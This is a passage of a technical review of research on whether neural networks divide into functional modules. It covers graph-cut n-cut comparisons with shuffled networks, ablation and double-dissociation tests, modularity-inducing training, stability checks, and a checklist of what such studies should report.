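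Networks trained on 60,000 random images learned nothing and were no easier to divide than their shuffled copies. Those trained on 3,000 memorised every label and divided at least as well as the digit networks. Filan and colleagues conclude that the structure is a by-product of learning, not of training alone. Random labels have no sub-tasks that a person could name, so a network can be easier to divide than all its shuffled copies without having comprehensible parts. The memorising networks also trained for longer, which makes the comparison with the digit networks less exact.

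Some tasks seem to encourage separation. Filan and colleagues placed two digits side by side in one image. In one version the digits were the same and the network had to name them, while in the other it had to give the last digit of their sum. The sum task should favor processing the two halves separately. After pruning, the gap between the n-cuts of trained and shuffled networks was 0.72 for the sum and 0.11 for the matching digits. With pictures of clothing, however, the difference was much smaller, with gaps of 0.41 and 0.35. When digits were mixed with pictures of vertical lines, the n-cuts fell between those for digits alone and lines alone, which counts against the idea that separate regions of these networks process separate kinds of input.

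### Ablation and coherence

Hod and colleagues test whether components have functions. They divide small networks into 16 components and ImageNet networks into 32, split each component by layer, and compare every resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They make four measurements:

- the fall in test accuracy when they disable the group, which measures importance;
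- the difference between the most and least affected classes, which measures whether the group serves particular classes;
- how strongly a single image, created by optimisation, can activate the whole group;
- how uncertain the network is about the class of that image.

The last three measure coherence. Two summaries then combine the groups in a network.

The Fisher statistic uses only ranks. A group that ranks first among the 20 gets a percentile of 0.025, a rank of second gets 0.075, and so on up to 0.975. The statistic is the average of −ln(percentile) across groups. It is 0.98 for groups no different from random ones, and larger if unusually many groups rank near the top. The effect measure uses the size of the result. For a group with result x and a random average of μ, it is 2x/(x + μ), which equals 1 when x = μ and never exceeds 2.

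The Fisher statistic and the effect measure can disagree because the Fisher statistic gives far more weight to high-ranking groups. Suppose a network has ten groups. Disabling any of four lowers accuracy by three times the random average, which ranks them first, while disabling any of the other six has no effect, which ranks them last. The Fisher statistic is (4 × 3.69 + 6 × 0.03)/10 = 1.49, well above 0.98, but the effect measure is (4 × 1.5 + 6 × 0)/10 = 0.6, well below 1. The method has found several important groups, but most of its groups are unimportant.

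These are the published results for graphs of the whole network's weights:

| Network | Accuracy fall: Fisher | Accuracy fall: effect | Class difference: Fisher | Image activation: Fisher | Image activation: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.123 | 0.91 | 1.32 | 1.003 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.837 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.998 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.682 | 2.12 | 1.46 | 0.871 |
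| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.205 | 0.49 | 1.72 | 1.043 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.926 | 1.13 | – | – |

Hod and colleagues conclude that their divisions contain a greater number of important groups than chance would produce, although the average group is not always more important than a random one. In VGG-16, an effect of 1.205 corresponds to a fall in accuracy about 50% larger than the average for random groups. The groups also tend to respond to common features of the input, but they seldom specialise in particular classes. In VGG-16, the fall in accuracy was spread across the classes more evenly than for random groups.

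The effect measure makes the groups look worse than they are. In the ten-group example, accuracy falls on average by 1.2 times the random average, yet the measure is only 0.6 because it rises more slowly as x grows. Random groups would also usually score below 1. If one has no effect and another has twice the average effect, their scores are 0 and 1.33, which average 0.67. A result of 0.84 or 0.93 is therefore not evidence that the components matter less than random groups. Computing the measure for the random groups would give the correct baseline.

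Other features of the tests may favour the components. The random groups match them in size and layer but not in total weight, so a component that happens to contain a layer's most heavily connected neurons could pass for that reason alone. The image test is also partly circular for activation graphs, because these graphs join neurons that respond to the same images, and a single image can naturally activate such neurons together. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the Fisher statistic for this test was 2.34 with an activation graph and 1.46 with a weight graph, although there was little difference in VGG-16.

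Splitting the components by layer creates a further mismatch. A weight graph has no edges within a layer, so the neurons in each tested group have no direct connections to one another. The tests never ablate the whole component, which the n-cut evaluates.

Redundancy is another possible explanation. If a component consists of near-copies of one neuron, disabling them all leaves no substitute, while disabling a random group leaves some copies working. Hod and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that redundancy is the whole explanation. First, activation graphs should be better at finding near-copies, but their groups are not consistently more important or coherent. Second, VGG networks trained without dropout or L2 regularisation, which should contain fewer copies, still gave high scores. However, the paper's ablation and image tables contain identical numbers for those networks. At least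 one set must be a copying error, so the second reason needs checking.

The clearest example comes from a task where it is obvious what a correct division should separate. Hod and colleagues clustered the first layer of networks trained to add two digits shown side by side in an image, and almost every group responded mainly to one half of the image. Random groups were less selective. An analyst could first try a new graph or objective on a task like this.

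Hod and colleagues describe their tests as a way to find groups worth examining, since the tests don't identify what a group does. The tests also measure only whether the network needs a group. Shilov and colleagues add the reverse test, which disables everything else in the group's layers to see whether the group is enough.

### Separating two functions by ablation

In a double dissociation, disabling one component harms performance on task 1 but not task 2, and disabling another does the opposite. This is stronger evidence of a division of labour than a drop in performance after disabling a single component, because every task might need that component. Neuroscientists treat double dissociation as the best evidence that two functions depend on separate parts of the brain.

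Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, applied it to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their activations from each step into the next. They trained the networks on 11 tasks from cognitive research and looked for separate parts of the network that support two of them. One task is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to judge which of two stimuli is stronger. Their score rises with damage to the targeted task and falls with damage to the task that should be spared.

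In networks with the softplus function, a smooth version of ReLU, two groups of neurons scored 0.59. In networks with tanh, an S-shaped function, the result depended on what the researchers disabled:

| What the researchers disabled in tanh networks | Double-dissociation score |
|---|---|
| Neurons grouped by the task that makes them vary most | 0.00 |
| Neurons grouped by a learned search | 0.08 |
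| Directions found by rotating the activation space | 0.37 |
| Directions found by a more general linear change | 0.47 |

A direction here is a weighted mixture of many neurons. To disable it, Saha and colleagues transform the activations, set the relevant coordinates to zero and reverse the transformation. The tanh networks support the two tasks partly separately, but none of the neuron groupings the researchers tried revealed this separation.

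This matters for graph cuts because cutting a neuron graph can return only groups of neurons. If those groups fail the ablation test, the problem may be the choice of nodes rather than the network. The alternative requires researchers to name the two functions in advance, whereas analysts often use graph cuts to discover functions. The evidence is also strongest for small recurrent networks. For vision and language models, Saha and colleagues judged most of the separation by which examples lie close together rather than by ablation.

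### Training networks to have separate parts

If ordinary networks divide poorly, researchers can train them to divide better. This also offers a test of whether greater separation brings specialisation.

In small pruned networks trained on digits, the eigenvalue regulariser described earlier lowered the n-cut by 1.60 but reduced accuracy somewhat. The n-cut also fell by 1.12 in the shuffled copies, so most of the improvement did not depend on how the weights were arranged. But the gap between trained and shuffled networks grew from 0.32 to 0.80, and seven of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies, compared with four without the regulariser.

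Filan and colleagues also tried to encourage separate groups of neurons by changing the weights before training. They gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6, and multiplied those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. The average size of the weights stays the same, because 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1, but connections between neurons with the same tag make up 46% of the weight between hidden layers instead of 10%. After ordinary training and pruning, the digit networks had an average n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 for the standard method and 9.20 for shuffled copies. Accuracy almost didn't change.

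That is a much larger effect than the regulariser's gap, but the components may simply be the original tags. Comparing the components with the tags would show whether training reorganised the groups, and ablating the components would show whether they had acquired functions. The method also failed in small convolutional networks, which averaged 10.15 on digits after pruning, slightly worse than the 10.00 averaged by their shuffled copies.

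Golechha and colleagues use a more direct penalty, the clusterability loss, which rewards a layer for keeping its squared weights inside assigned groups. Ordinary networks score little better than chance on this measure, but the results for Pythia-70m, a small language model, show how easily training can change that:

| Groups | Chance | Before training with the loss | After two passes through the data |
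|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.95 |

The groups are arbitrary blocks of neighbouring neurons, so the training creates a division rather than revealing one. The researchers completely separated the groups in a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, and the model still solved the task.

Modular training did not produce specialisation. An earlier version of the work, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), reported that groups in a modular CIFAR-10 network specialised in particular classes, but it showed results only for the modular network. Ordinary networks specialise in the same way, as noted earlier, so there is no reason to credit modular training. The modular version of the Gemma language model also performed worse than the ordinary one.

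The results for GPT-2 are unclear because the 2025 paper contains opposite interpretations of them. According to the main text, for most examples, only one or two groups in the modular model could solve the example alone, but according to the appendix, three groups often could.

The remaining benefit of modularity is smaller circuits. The researchers removed the connections that each CIFAR-10 network did not need to recognise a given class, then counted the parameters left. The ordinary network's circuits were on average 61.25% larger than the modular network's. For digit-recognition networks, the ten published differences average about 38%.

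Golechha and colleagues argue that the smaller circuits can't result merely from the penalty removing connections between groups, since these make up only 1,024 of the model's 271,424 parameters. But the number removed should be compared with the size of the circuits, not the whole model. According to the 2024 paper's chart, the circuits take up about 1% of the model or less, or some 2,700 parameters, so losing 1,024 could shrink them considerably. The count also seems too low, because a 64 by 64 layer divided into four equal groups has 1,024 connections inside the groups and 3,072 between them. The smaller circuits may therefore be a direct consequence of the penalty. They are still easier to inspect, but they aren't evidence that the network has reorganised its computation.

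*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) also addresses the problem that separating a network into parts does not give those parts meaningful roles. Its method makes groups of neurons compete for each input. The paper reports that the groups' activity correlates with the input's class, and that the network stays nearly as accurate as usual. Because the routing decides which group handles each input, ablating the groups would test specialisation better than measuring this correlation.

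### Stability across runs, data and graphs

An analyst should not interpret a component that disappears when the analysis is repeated. The easiest thing to vary between runs is the algorithm's random starting point. Wang sets a good example with the ten runs on GPT-2's heads described earlier, and reports the lowest agreement as well as the average.

Results for individual nodes are more informative. Earlier research identified three heads in GPT-2 that copy a name into the model's answer. In every one of Wang's runs, two of them were in the same component as the five known copying heads, and the third was not. This split is perfectly stable but separates heads with the same known role, so stability alone does not show that components match functions.

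An analyst can also record the share of runs in which each pair of nodes falls in the same component. Nodes that stay together in at least nine runs out of ten, for example, form a core that is safer to interpret than the full component from any single run.

Divisions of a layered graph can agree closely across runs simply because they separate early layers from late ones. That split would probably appear in nearly every run, and also in shuffled copies of the network, so measuring the agreement among divisions of a shuffled copy shows how much stability to expect without any learned structure.

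Graphs built from activations or gradients also depend on the inputs, so an analyst should build one graph from each half of the data and compare the components. A graph of weights doesn't depend on the inputs, but it may change when researchers retrain the network from different initial weights. Neurons in two separately trained networks have no natural correspondence, so researchers have to compare properties such as component sizes, n-cuts and ablation effects rather than which neurons each component contains.

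Changing the definition of an edge is the hardest test to pass. Hod and colleagues found no clear difference in scores between weight graphs and activation graphs, but groups with similar scores can contain different neurons. Lange and colleagues compared groups directly and found that those based on causes agreed little with those based on effects. The algorithm matters too, as Fernando and Guitchounts showed by trying four methods on Llama. When divisions disagree, a conclusion drawn from one of them applies only to the edges and method the analyst used, though that division is not necessarily wrong.

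### Why accurate segmentation does not show use

Token graphs seem easier to test because an analyst can compare their components with labelled objects. High accuracy shows that the features contain enough information to outline the objects, but not that the model divides the picture this way or uses the division.

TokenCut illustrates the difference. It bases its edges on similarities between patches' keys, whereas attention compares queries with keys, so the model never calculates the similarities in the graph. TokenCut also takes the keys from the last layer, so only the final attention step can use them.

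The score also depends heavily on the analyst's choices. Lin and colleagues greatly raised TokenCut's score on DINOv3 by rescaling the features without changing the model, so the improvement can't reflect a change in how the model groups patches. Some of the accuracy may come from the photograph rather than from anything the model has learned, since Shi and Malik found regions using brightness alone. Cutting a graph of pixel colours would provide a baseline. The noise test described earlier can reveal boundaries that the model imposes on any picture, but passing it isn't evidence that the model uses the components either.

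Testing whether the model uses the components requires an intervention. An analyst could take the components from a middle layer, block attention between them in the later layers, and measure how much the output changes. The control would block the same number of connections across random boundaries of similar length and shape. If blocking across the real boundaries changes the output about as much as the control does, the components describe the picture but probably not the model's computation.

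### The minimum to report

A reader needs enough information to tell a real division from one that the method would have produced anyway. For a graph of neurons or heads, that means at least the following:

1. The nodes and the exact formula for edge weights, including the treatment of negative values, the diagonal and differences in scale, and any nodes or edges left out.
2. The objective, the algorithm, the number of random starts and the number of components or resolution, with the reason for choosing it and the other values tried.
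3. For each component, the number of nodes in each layer, the volume and the share of edge weight that leaves it.
4. The n-cut divided by k for the trained network, shuffled copies and an untrained network, with the size of the gap as well as its significance. If the network is pruned, topology-preserving shuffles should be included.
5. The effect of disabling every component, not just the most striking one, alongside random groups with the same number of nodes in each layer and, if possible, a similar total weight.
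6. The effect of each ablation on at least one task that the component should not affect.
7. The agreement between divisions across random starts, across halves of the data if the graph uses data, and with at least one other reasonable definition of an edge.
8. The number of components that failed the tests, and the correction for testing many at once.

The segmentation score for a token graph should be reported alongside the results for noise images and for a graph of pixel colours. A claim that the model uses the groups also needs an ablation with random boundaries as the control.
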